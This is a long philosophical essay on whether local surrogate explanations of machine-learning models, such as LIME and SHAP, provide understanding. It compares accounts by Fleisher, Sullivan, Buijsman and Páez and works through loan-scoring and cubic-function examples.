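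The regress depends on the assumption that an imperfect model always needs another model to explain its relation to its target. That seems false for surrogates, because anyone with access to both models can enter the same input, such as an income of 60 in the loan example, and compare the outputs. The other half of the dilemma leaves out locality, as Rudin's argument did, since a surrogate that was exact near one applicant would not be superfluous to that applicant. Afroogh and colleagues define faithfulness as similarity between the two models' internal processes. A surrogate fails that standard however well it predicts, but whether an explanation has to describe internal processes is a separate question. They accept that these tools help developers find faults in models, and object mainly to offering the results to users as explanations.

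### Fleisher's version of the argument

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection and sets it out as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the black-box model.
2. The explanation represents the black-box model with imperfect accuracy.
3. If an explanation computes a different function and is imperfectly accurate, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

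The conclusion is that such explanations do not provide significant understanding. This is weaker than the claim that the understanding is ersatz, and so easier to defend. It would still be damaging, because a surrogate that gives people too little understanding for their purposes is of little use to them.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. LIME replaces a complicated function with a weighted sum because the two are different, and the sum sometimes gives the wrong output. Fleisher disputes the third premise by appealing to an account of understanding. On this account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation containing information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity of the kind Woodward describes, though it may have exceptions. The reply therefore still treats explanation as causal.

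Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a partly false theory can provide it. Students who learn Newtonian mechanics gain some understanding of why objects fall, even though general relativity is more accurate.

### The ideal gas law

Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model an idealization if it helps to show what matters in the thing the model represents. Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law,

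PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

Here a reflects how strongly the molecules of a particular gas attract one another, and b reflects how much space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 50 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 40.

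Fleisher treats a surrogate as an idealized model of another model. The ideal gas law is also an idealized model. It misdescribes how molecules interact and its predictions are imperfect, but Fleisher thinks students clearly understand gases better after learning it. If so, these two faults are not enough to prevent significant understanding. Fleisher also says there is a consensus among philosophers who work on understanding that idealized models can provide it.

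A model can be false without being a useful idealization, so Fleisher needs a way to distinguish the two. Fleisher proposes that good idealizations simplify, indicate which factors make no difference, and isolate one causal pattern among many. Fleisher treats these features as evidence that an idealization is good, but not as proof.

LIME simplifies a neural network by leaving out nearly everything it computes, much as the ideal gas law leaves out the forces between molecules. Anyone with enough time could work out a LIME surrogate's output with pen and paper. Fleisher concedes that a crude mistake can also make a model simple, so simplicity counts in a model's favour only if the model also predicts well.

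A modeller can flag that something makes no difference by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so when the ideal gas law sets the attraction to zero and still predicts the pressure, they learn that the attraction hardly matters under ordinary conditions. Fleisher thinks that LIME does something similar when it greys out parts of an image or leaves features out of a chart.

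But flagging works only for people who can recognize the false value as false. A loan applicant who sees a zero next to "income" has no background knowledge to compare it with, and the zero may be seriously misleading. The one-feature surrogate for the bank's model keeps only debt, so it gives income a zero, even though an extra ten thousand dollars of income would have secured the loan.

Vampire bats must feed every night, and those that find blood often share it with those that don't. Biologists have explained how this could evolve by modelling the bats as pairs of players in a repeated game, where helping those who help in return benefits a player in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve, but the modellers left them out to isolate the effect of reciprocity. Fleisher argues that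 LIME likewise leaves out the effects of large changes in order to show the effects of small ones. An applicant deciding what to do next will usually learn more from the effect of a slightly higher income than from that of an enormous one.

This is a good defence of locality, but it is in tension with the claim about flagging. If LIME is flagging, a zero means that the feature makes no difference, but if it is isolating a pattern, the feature may still make a large difference that LIME leaves out. Biologists who assume an infinite population know which kind of falsehood they are using, whereas readers of a LIME chart cannot tell from the chart.

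Fleisher claims only to have shown that nothing in principle stops surrogates from providing understanding. LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered most, and Fleisher allows that successful uses of surrogates may be rare at present. The third premise is that an explanation that computes a different function and is imperfectly accurate probably gives little understanding. This would be true if most of today's surrogates fail, but Fleisher's examples from science show that these two faults cannot be the whole reason for the failures.

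### Sullivan's test

Some idealizations fail. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of a nitrogen pollution model built by the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways, and it was later dropped. Sullivan thinks Fleisher shows what LIME is meant to do without checking whether it succeeds, and proposes a way to check.

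The check relies on the philosopher Michael Strevens's view of idealization, on which a model should keep the difference-makers and distort only what makes no difference. The ideal gas law meets this standard at low pressure, where the forces it leaves out make almost no difference. Physicists can show this by deriving increasingly accurate equations from statistical mechanics. The terms that these equations add to the law shrink towards zero at low pressure.

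Sullivan suggests three possible rules for surrogates. Let b be the black-box model, e the surrogate and X the full set of features in an input.

- **Map:** b(x) = e(x) for every input x. The surrogate always gives the same output as the model.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Removing those features leaves the model's decision unchanged.
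- **Prob:** P(rule(x)) > t for every input x. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Surrogates fail the map rule. Sullivan reports that the best method in a 2019 comparison only approached 85% agreement with the black-box model, and that LIME often scored lower. The figure comes from *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, which introduced MUSE, a rival method that describes a model's behaviour separately in different regions of its inputs. LIME scored higher than MUSE on four of six datasets in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), which compared the two methods on neural networks. LIME's fidelity ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 across the six datasets, and MUSE's from 0.72 to 0.88. Neither came close to perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement would not show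 that a surrogate relies on the right features, as the dispute over COMPAS illustrates.

The elimination rule addresses that problem, and one can apply it to a single decision. The loan surrogate that keeps only debt fails because it treats income as irrelevant. Removing income from an application means replacing it with another value, and replacing it with 50 changes the decision from refusal to approval. Sullivan knows of no experiment that has tested surrogates this way. The rule is also not sufficient alone, because a surrogate that gave every feature some weight would treat nothing as irrelevant and would pass automatically, however wrong its weights were. Sullivan suggests that a successful surrogate may have to satisfy both map and elimination.

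The probabilistic rule is less strict, so it may suit a developer who is looking for faults in a model and can tolerate some false leads. Sullivan thinks it suits applicants less well, because they want to know the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one. Even a probability of 0.8 may be too low to support a causal claim.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as idealizations in Strevens's sense if they are meant to identify causes. The surrogates do not match the model's outputs closely enough, and other researchers have built classifiers that hide their most important feature from both methods. The surrogates may therefore distort factors that do make a difference to the model's outputs.

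This verdict applies a stricter standard to surrogates than to the ideal gas law. The gas law also fails the map rule when it is applied across all pressures. It counts as a success because physicists use it at low pressure and use other equations at high pressure. LIME's inventors likewise claim only that a surrogate is accurate near one input. An average over a whole dataset does not show whether the surrogate for one applicant is good enough near that applicant.

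Sullivan considers two ways to turn the failure into a success. People could use LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. But someone would have to decide how to weigh the methods when they conflict, and several explanations at once may confuse people. Alternatively, surrogates may be a new kind of idealization. Scientists usually distort particular cases to reveal something general, whereas LIME distorts a model's general behaviour to describe one case. Sullivan tentatively calls this "hasty generalization" and says it would need its own justification.

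### Where a surrogate stops working

Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law fails before they use it. They can write the more accurate equation as a series,

PV/nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …,

where v is the volume per mole, and B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. When the gas is thin, v is large and every term after the 1 is small. When the terms are no longer small, it is time to use a different equation.

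LIME's closeness function does not establish a similar range for a surrogate, because setting its width to 10 thousand dollars does not make the model any more linear within that distance of the applicant.

A fidelity figure is more informative. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that their estimate of faithfulness could help users choose between kinds of surrogate, though they left this for future work. However, a single figure is an average and does not show where the errors are. The loan surrogate has an R² of 0.82 over all seven rows, but it is within 0.02 of the model on five of them and too low by 0.20 at an income of 60 and by 0.10 at an income of 20.

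These individual errors partly describe the surrogate's range, since they show that it is accurate for this applicant when either income or debt alone changes by 10. The table does not show where between 50 and 60 the income weight stops being reliable. It also contains no input in which both features change, so it cannot be used to check the fitted sum of 0.68 for an income of 50 and a debt of 10.

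One could try to imitate the physicists and add a correction term. With debt fixed at 20, the model's outputs at incomes of 30, 40 and 50 fit the curve

0.40 + 0.012d + 0.0002d²,

where d is the difference from the applicant's income. The last term is small for small changes and grows for large ones, so it might serve as a warning. At an income of 20, the curve gives 0.24, close to the model's 0.26. At an income of 60, it gives 0.72, but the model gives 0.86. The correction works in one direction and falls well short in the other. In the series for gases, each further term comes from a more detailed description of the molecules. For a black-box model there is no such theory.

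The lack of a theory is not a decisive problem by itself. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature, dates from the 1660s, and people can find the limits of such a law by measurement. Measurements of carbon dioxide in one laboratory apply to carbon dioxide everywhere, but the range of the loan surrogate applies only to one applicant and one version of one model, so the bank would have to measure it again for the next applicant.

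At least the measurements take little computation. With two features, the bank could try ten values of each and check the surrogate on all 100 combinations. It could then tell the applicant whether the weights are accurate to within 0.02 for incomes and debts in a stated range. With 100 features there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, so the bank could check only a sample. It could then say that the surrogate is accurate for, say, 95% of inputs drawn in a certain way, which is a version of Sullivan's probabilistic rule. So a surrogate can have something like the gas law's known range, but someone has to measure and state that range, because the weights alone don't give it.

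### Whether more correct explanations help people understand

Fleisher's third premise is partly a claim about people, since it says they probably gain little understanding from imperfect explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how people's understanding changes as explanations become less correct. Their 200 participants looked at wavy curves and predicted whether an AI would assign each to class A or B. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew its rule, which put a curve in class A if it contained a particular peak and in class B if it contained a particular valley. The peak or valley took up 15% of the curve and was hard to distinguish from the random ups and downs around it.

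A heatmap on each curve highlighted the part the AI had supposedly used. For one group, the highlighting was in the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. Participants made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each one. They then made 20 more without seeing the answers, and finally described the rule they thought the AI was using. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

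| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The evidence for a fall between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 14.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. Accuracy changed little between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further fall of ten points or more. Baer and colleagues take this to suggest a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which explanations stop helping.

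The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Lower correctness mainly reduced how many people worked out how to predict the AI at all.

These results partly support both sides. Some participants did well with heatmaps that were only 85% correct, as Fleisher would expect. But heatmaps that were 70% correct were already of little use, so usefulness depends heavily on how imperfect an explanation is. The results also suggest ersatz understanding. In the groups with 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although these groups predicted it little better than chance. With fully correct heatmaps, the figure was 59%. Even among the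 23 participants who predicted well with correct heatmaps, 9 described the wrong rule and 2 reported no pattern.

The 85% in this experiment is not comparable to the 85% that Sullivan cites. Baer and colleagues measured how much of the highlighting was in the right place, while Sullivan's figure measures how often two models give the same output. A surrogate could match nearly all of a model's outputs and still point to the wrong features. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

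The study also did not test weighted sums. Its heatmaps showed participants where to look, but participants had to work out the rule themselves, and more than half failed even when the highlighting was perfect. A surrogate's full equation gives people an explicit rule, which might be easier to use than a heatmap when it is accurate but might also mislead them more when it is not.

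## The view that causal explanation is the wrong standard

Watson, Fleisher and Sullivan disagree about surrogates, but all ask whether a surrogate captures what a model's output causally depends on. Stefan Buijsman and Andrés Páez think this is the wrong question. Buijsman applied Woodward's causal account to machine learning in 2022, but in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* (2026) he argues that a trained model is a mathematical object whose outputs, strictly speaking, have no causes. Páez argues that the "explanations" people produce in AI have little in common with scientific explanations, and that we should judge surrogates by how well they help people understand a model.

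### The model as a function and as a specification

Buijsman's case rests partly on how textbooks present machine learning. They start with pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), such as the details of past borrowers and whether each repaid. A training procedure then searches for a function f: X → Y whose outputs come as close as possible to the recorded ones. On this view, the bank's model is the function f, and the applicant's score is its value at one point, f(40, 20) = 0.40. That is the same kind of fact as 7 + 5 = 12, and no event made it true. Buijsman thinks people who ask for explanations of a model want insight into the function, not into the physical process that calculates it. Some explanation methods already work directly on the function, including one that highlights the pixels of an image where the function's gradient is steepest.

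Buijsman also draws on the philosophy of software. A bank can run the same lending program on two servers and later replace both machines without replacing the program. The program also sets a standard for whether a machine runs it correctly. If a faulty memory chip made a server return 0.54 for our applicant, the bank's engineers would say that the server had malfunctioned, not that the model's score was 0.54. Several philosophers conclude that software is an abstract artifact, a specification that people create for a purpose and that machines carry out well or badly. Buijsman agrees, and infers that the causal steps inside a machine are not part of the model.

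### Dependence without causes

Buijsman argues that even if scores have no causes, their dependence on the inputs is enough to explain them. Philosophers have described such explanations outside computing. *Explanatory Abstractions* (Jansson and Saatsi 2016) discusses a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, regardless of the strawberries' physical properties.

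Some philosophers think this explains the mother's failure by showing that she had to fail whatever the physical details. Jansson and Saatsi disagree. If someone knows that she was bound to fail with 23 strawberries but not what would have let her succeed, it is doubtful that they have an explanation at all. Someone who also knows that 24 would have worked has a limited one, and someone who knows the general rule has a good one. Knowledge about other numbers can account for this improvement, but independence from the physical details cannot, because it is the same in every case.

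Counterfactuals are harder to make sense of in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020), in *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, extend counterfactual accounts to explanations of one mathematical fact by another. As Buijsman describes it, their theory compares impossible as well as possible worlds to find the one most similar to ours. Counterfactuals about a model's inputs rarely require impossible worlds. "If the income had been 50, the score would have been 0.54" is about the same function's value at another input, which anyone with access to the program can find by running it. Only a question such as "What if this very function had returned 0.54 for 40 and 20?" requires us to suppose that a mathematical truth is false, and a loan applicant has no reason to ask it.

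Buijsman then takes the four conditions on interventions from Woodward's 2003 book, removes the word "cause" and asks how many still hold. For a change of income from 40 to 50, they come out roughly as follows:

1. The change sets the income. The imagined case simply is one in which the income is 50.
2. The new value does not depend on anything else. The income stays at 50 whatever the applicant's employer pays.
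3. The change affects the score only through the income. A function of two numbers offers no other route.
4. The change is unrelated to anything else that affects the score. This holds if the debt stays at 20.

Buijsman concludes that changes to a model's inputs meet all of Woodward's conditions except the presence of causation. They meet the others easily because Woodward wrote those conditions to exclude such things as placebo effects and doctors who treat only strong patients, which cannot arise in a function. Removing causation also removes the direction of explanation. In Woodward's account, intervening on the score would not change the income, so the score cannot explain the income. Without causation, only an equation relates the two, and an equation can be read in either direction. Buijsman recognizes this as the main worry about the proposal.

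### Why explanation runs from inputs to outputs

The worry is that the flagpole problem also arises for machine-learning models. People can often infer a model's inputs from its outputs, and Buijsman notes that researchers can often infer the training data too. If inputs and outputs depend counterfactually on each other, it is unclear why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse.

Jansson and Saatsi answer that the backward counterfactuals are indeterminate. Having 23 strawberries fixes the mother's inability to divide them evenly by three, but her inability does not fix the number at 23, because she would also fail with 22 or 25. Since an explanans should fix its explanandum, only the number can be the explanans here.

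The loan surrogate is asymmetric in the same way. An income of 40 and a debt of 20 fix its output at 0.408, but that output does not fix the inputs, because an income of 52 and a debt of 30 also give 0.408. The asymmetry disappears when the surrogate keeps only debt, since each output then corresponds to exactly one debt and the surrogate passes the test in both directions. *Facing asymmetry* (Jäntgen 2021) shows that this difficulty is general. A counterfactual theory gets the direction right on its own when many values of the explanans correspond to one value of the explanandum, but not when a mathematical relation is one-to-one. Jäntgen suggests accepting that such explanations run both ways. That may be tolerable in pure mathematics, but it would be strange to say that the score explains the debt merely because LIME's user set the number of features to one.

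Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, argues that Jansson and Saatsi's account and several others fail because dependence can be symmetric where explanation is not. Buijsman reports two of Lange's examples. In the first, a window broken by a rock would be intact if nobody had thrown the rock. But if the window had been intact, then probably nobody would have thrown the rock, since that is a smaller change to what happened than making the glass bulletproof. In the strawberry example, the dependence also becomes symmetric when we describe the outcome more fully. If each of the three children got seven strawberries and two were left over, there must have been 23.

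Machine learning makes this problem worse for Jansson and Saatsi, as Buijsman admits. Existing tools find the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, and they can return a single answer once someone has chosen a measure of distance. For the loan surrogate, the closest inputs by straight-line distance that give a score of 0.5 are an income of about 43.0 and a debt of about 16.4. This is a definite answer to what the inputs would have been if the score had been 0.5, yet the score does not explain the applicant's income.

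Buijsman's own solution relies on the order in which a program runs. The bank's program has to receive the income and debt before it can calculate a score from them, and any machine that runs the program has to follow this order. Changing the input changes the output, but if an engineer overwrites the output during a run, the input stays the same.

### Whether causation comes back in

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) distinguishes the function, which is a model's input-output profile, from the model that computes it. A mathematical function is just a set of pairs, so the order of execution belongs to the computation and not to the function. Buijsman used textbooks to argue that people want insight into the function rather than the process that calculates it, but the solution to the asymmetry problem relies on that process.

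Buijsman can reply that the order is part of the program's specification, which is abstract too. This is reasonable, since two programs can use the same equation in opposite directions. One might calculate a pole's height from its shadow, and the other the shadow from the pole's height. But order is not enough. A lending program might record the applicant's reference number before it calculates the score, and the number would not explain the score. As Buijsman says, it matters which values the program uses to determine which others. We can tell this from the fact that changing the input alters the output, while overwriting the output leaves the input unchanged. Interventionists distinguish causes from effects in the same way. Buijsman even says that we can "rely on the asymmetry of causation in these concrete implementations".

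So causation still plays a role, at least as the source of an explanation's direction. Not every non-causal account has to rely on causation for this. *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry* (Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, 2018) treats explanations as inferences and argues that this approach handles asymmetry better than causal accounts do. Buijsman instead expects different kinds of explanation to get their direction from different sources.

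Someone who holds the opposite view can go further and say that the thing being explained is a concrete event. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, whom Buijsman quotes, describe a network's processing of a mammogram as a causal process. Buijsman accepts that running a model on a computer involves a causal process but denies that explanations of the model are about that process.

When someone presses the keys for 7 + 5 on a pocket calculator, the display shows 12. No event caused 7 + 5 to equal 12, but pressing the keys caused the display to show 12, and pressing 8 instead of 7 would have made it show 13. Likewise, nothing caused f(40, 20) to equal 0.40, but entering 40 and 20 caused the bank's system to return 0.40 on the day of the application. An applicant who asks why they got this score is asking about that event. The mathematical fact is only part of the answer, because the system returned 0.40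 partly by computing f correctly and partly because someone entered those numbers.

Páez rejects this kind of reply in *Axe the X in XAI*, calling causal talk about neural networks "purely analogical" because the signals between artificial neurons are numbers, not physical quantities. The computer's circuits do have causes and effects, but nobody can match these to the network's mathematical operations, and each run may use different physical parts.

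This is a good objection to theories on which a cause must transmit something physical, such as energy, to its effect. It is a much weaker objection to Woodward's theory, which requires only that intervening on one variable changes another. The same income can correspond to different voltages on different days, just as a pigeon trained to peck at red can respond to many shades of red, but we can still change the income and observe the score. Páez allows that a theory like Woodward's would suit machine learning better than theories about physical processes, and later writes that people who use local methods "know what caused the output".

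### What Buijsman's view changes in practice

Buijsman's view changes very little for someone checking a surrogate. The loan surrogate still has to give the right score for other incomes and debts, and its user would still check this by running the program. Watson's statement that a large weight reflects a large causal effect on the output would be strictly false, but "causal effect" could be replaced with "dependence" without changing any of the numbers.

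The views do differ when a machine malfunctions. Suppose a fault makes the bank's server read every income above 45 as 45. LIME queries the server, so its weights would describe the faulty system. They could be a correct explanation of what happened to an applicant whom the server refused, but they would be a wrong explanation of the abstract model. Anyone who takes Buijsman's view must therefore assume that the machine works properly before treating LIME's weights as facts about the model.

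Buijsman's view also allows explanations that surrogates cannot give, such as one based on a theorem about fairness. Suppose more women than men carry a disease. Then any test that estimates people's risk must have at least one of three faults: it skews the estimates for one sex, gives healthy people of one sex a higher average risk, or gives carriers of one sex a higher average risk. The theorem explains why a model that is fair in one of these respects is unfair in another, which a surrogate's weights, fitted near one patient, would not help to explain.

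Lange (2021) argues that counterfactual accounts make explanatory power too easy to achieve in mathematics. If that also holds for models, dependence alone is not enough for explanation, because a surrogate could correctly answer many questions about other inputs and still not explain the score.

### Páez's case for dropping "explanation"

Páez mainly objects that scientific explanations have to be true. As Rudin argued, a surrogate is never wholly true of the model it approximates, so it cannot be an explanation in this sense. One could redefine "explanation" or drop the truth requirement. Páez prefers to stop looking for a single definition and ask whether surrogates provide understanding, after which it hardly matters whether we call them explanations.

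This complaint assumes a stricter standard than Woodward's, which requires only approximate truth under some interventions. A surrogate that is accurate near one applicant can meet Woodward's standard. Páez also argues that nobody can truthfully explain a network's output from its internal parameters, because many parameter settings give equivalent models and we cannot verify which one produced the output. But a developer can open the model's file and read the setting it uses, even though many settings fit the training data.

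Páez has a better objection to counterfactual methods. They usually change one feature while holding the others fixed, as if features were causally independent, but a higher income might help the applicant pay off debt. Páez argues that counterfactuals need a space of possibilities, which only laws or a causal model can supply. This seems right for questions about the applicant's life, but for questions about the bank's model, the model itself determines a score for every income and debt someone might enter.

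Páez treats understanding as a kind of success. A student who has learned that carbon dioxide causes global warming can give the right answer in an exam without understanding why the planet is warming. To understand why, the student must grasp how the parts of the climate system fit together, and we can tell whether they do by what they can work out. Páez adopts the view of the philosophers Kuorikoski and Ylikoski that people understand something if they can say what would have happened in other circumstances and how to bring about a desired change. Being able to repair or game a system also counts as evidence of understanding. Fleisher's account likewise requires people to use what they have learned, but it keeps the explanation and its causal content, whereas Páez makes successful use the standard.

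### Surrogates as toy models

Scientists use very simple "toy" models, such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, to get a basic grasp of complicated things. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez argues that the simplest surrogates can give a similar grasp of black-box models. These toy surrogates are short rule lists, small decision trees and simple weighted sums. They are global, meaning they describe a model's behaviour over all its inputs, so the usual LIME surrogate is not one of them.

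Bastani, Kim and Bastani, for example, extracted a decision tree from a random forest that classifies patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but people who used it answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who used a list of rules. A patient can follow the tree's branches to see how lower cholesterol combined with less smoking would change the classification.

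Páez denies that toy surrogates are idealizations of the usual kinds. Physicists sometimes simplify a problem because they cannot yet solve the full version, and hope to restore the missing details later. But restoring all the details of a surrogate would only turn it back into the black-box model. Other idealizations keep only the true difference-makers, as Strevens requires. Páez thinks surrogates cannot do this either, because many equally accurate surrogates may use different features and there is "no known ground truth" to choose between them. Whether a surrogate is good must therefore depend partly on who is using it and for what.

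The last step does not follow. When researchers fit models to a fixed set of data, several models often do equally well, and the data cannot show which is right. But someone who fits a surrogate to a model they can query can test it further, because the black-box model is the ground truth for its own behaviour. If one surrogate relies on age and another on race, they can change the race in an application, leave the age alone and see whether the score changes.

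Two of Páez's other examples are also not surrogates in this sense. One is a checklist, based on 165,000 cases, for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only age and past failures to appear in court, but does about as well as random forests trained on 64 features. The other is a list of rules for predicting strokes. Their designers fitted them to data rather than to another model's outputs. The two examples therefore support Rudin's advice to replace black-box models at least as well as they support Páez's advice to imitate them.

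### Judging a surrogate by its use

Páez requires that a toy surrogate approximate the black-box model reasonably well and that studies show its intended users can understand it. The second requirement would exclude much current work. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 included a user study.

Páez also thinks local methods cannot provide understanding by themselves. Repeating the sampling may change their results, and users learn isolated facts without the general picture they need to reason about new cases. In one experiment that Páez cites, heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an image classifier helped people very little in predicting its output for new images. On this view, a bank should first give applicants something like a small decision tree that covers all incomes and debts, and only then a surrogate for their own case.

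Neither the heatmap study nor the one by Baer and colleagues tested weighted sums. An applicant can use the loan surrogate to work out other scores, and Páez identifies this ability with understanding. He also counts simple weighted sums as toy surrogates when they are global. Local sums differ from these only in the range of cases they cover, so whether they help people is a question to test with users, by asking them to predict the model's scores for new applications near their own.

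If surrogates are judged by their use, the same surrogate can also be adequate for one person but not for another. The version that keeps only debt predicts a score of 0.558 if the applicant halves the debt to 10, and the model gives 0.55. An applicant with savings could rely on it and get the loan. But it gives income a weight of zero, which might mislead an applicant who gets a raise to 50 into not reapplying, and would mislead an auditor who wants to know which features the model uses. Páez deliberately accepts that the verdict depends on the user, and lists developers, operators, patients and auditors among those with different needs. But each verdict still depends on whether the surrogate correctly predicts what the model would do after the change that user cares about, which is Woodward's question applied to fewer changes.

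People can also use a model successfully without knowing what it does. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some of the people who predicted the AI well described the wrong rule. Páez wants to judge understanding by what people can do, and these people could predict but could not say what they were relying on. This might be good enough for a developer who only needs to anticipate errors, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to be able to state the reason for it.

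## Whether the linear weights state true counterfactuals

Under any of these standards, a useful surrogate has to predict what the model would do with other inputs. Read as a counterfactual, the loan surrogate's weight of +0.0125 for income means that the score would have been 0.0125 higher if the applicant had entered another thousand dollars of income. Whether such a statement is true depends heavily on the neighbourhood, as two models small enough to work out by hand show.

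### One input, two opposite slopes

Suppose a model has a single feature x and gives the score

f(x) = x³ − x.

Someone wants to explain its score of 0 at x = 0. They draw altered inputs from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, count them all equally, and fit a straight line. The best-fitting slope is the average of x · f(x) divided by the average of x². For this distribution the average of x² is s² and the average of x⁴ is 3s⁴, so the slope is

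(3s⁴ − s²) / s² = 3s² − 1.

The line passes through the origin because the curve is symmetric about it. With s = 0.5 the slope is −0.25, which implies that raising x lowers the score. With s = 1 the slope is +2, which implies that raising x increases the score steeply, although the model and the input are the same.

Each line also crosses the model's curve at x = 0 and at x = ±1.73s. With s = 0.5, both the line and the model give −0.22 at x = 0.87. With s = 1, both give 3.46 at x = 1.73. So each surrogate gives the actual score for the actual input and a correct, different score for a changed input, which is all that Woodward's second and third minimal conditions require.

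Those two conditions exclude very little here. Any line through the origin with a nonzero slope above −1 meets them, because it crosses the curve at two more points. The tangent at x = 0, which has a slope of −1, fails them because it touches the curve nowhere else, even though no line is more accurate for very small changes. It passes only if one allows a margin of error, as Buijsman does. At x = 0.1, for example, the tangent gives −0.1 and the model gives −0.099.

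That leaves Woodward's first condition, approximate truth, and the range over which the generalization is invariant. The surrogates differ greatly in both.

| Standard deviation s | Slope | R² over the neighbourhood | Within 0.1 of the score for changes up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 0.999 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.577 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | +2 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The flat line in the third row implies that x makes no difference, but it stays close to the score over three times as wide a range as the line with slope +2. R² is a poor guide to choosing between s = 0.5 and s = 1 because it is higher for s = 1, whose slope has the wrong sign for every change smaller than 1.

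Between x = −2 and x = 2, however, the line with slope +2 is never wrong by more than 2, and no other straight line has a smaller maximum error. So for changes of up to 2, the score changes by +2 per unit of x, give or take 2 in total. For changes of up to 0.4, it changes by −0.97 per unit, give or take 0.06 in total. These statements are compatible because, with a margin of 2, the first allows the score to rise or fall for any change smaller than 1. They seem to conflict only when someone reports the slopes without the ranges and margins.

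The sign of a weight can also depend on the width of the neighbourhood when the classifier is real. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, plotted the weight of the word "came" in one document against the width. The weight was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. LIME's default for text is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

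### Why a smaller neighbourhood is not always better

In the cubic example, shrinking the neighbourhood corrects the slope, which settles near −1, because the altered inputs themselves move closer to x = 0. Ordinary LIME, however, draws its altered inputs independently of the neighbourhood's width and uses the width only to decide how much each one counts. As the width shrinks, the fit depends almost entirely on the original input, and one point cannot determine a slope.

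Gaudel and colleagues observed this with a random forest trained on data about wines. LIME gave an informative explanation for one wine at its default width of 0.75, but every weight was zero at 0.1. Increasing the width to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Their alternative, S-LIME, draws the altered inputs from a distribution that narrows as the width decreases. If the model is smooth, the weights then approach its gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each feature.

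A random forest's output is constant within small regions and jumps between them. Its gradient is therefore zero at most inputs, and so are the weights of a sufficiently narrow S-LIME surrogate. These weights correctly imply the counterfactual that a tiny change to the input would have made no difference. But that doesn't help a loan applicant who wants to know whether earning another five thousand dollars would change the decision. Gaudel and colleagues suggest a larger width or a rule-based surrogate in such cases. The width has to suit the size of the change someone is asking about, so the software cannot set it without that information. S-LIME also cannot be used for text, where a word is either present or absent.

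LIME's weights can mislead even when the model is exactly linear and a linear surrogate could in principle match it perfectly. In *Explaining the Explainer*, the first mathematical analysis of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a version for tabular data that divides each feature into bins. They proved that each feature's weight is proportional to the model's rate of change in that feature, but the constant of proportionality varies from feature to feature. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. The signs are right, but anyone comparing the sizes would wrongly conclude that x₁ matters almost three times as much as x₂. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the weight of x₂ vanished.

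They also showed that the surrogate generally gets the score wrong at the very input it is meant to explain. This makes it hard for such a surrogate to meet Woodward's second condition, which the lines in the cubic example met easily. One reason for the error is the bins, and another is that the neighbourhood is not centred on the applicant. The altered inputs cluster around the average of the training data, and those closer to the applicant get more weight, so the weighted distribution is a bell curve centred between the average and the applicant.

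These results apply only to one simplified version of the method. In their later paper on the default software, Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed that the method behaves well on linear models but found misleading artifacts for models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do.

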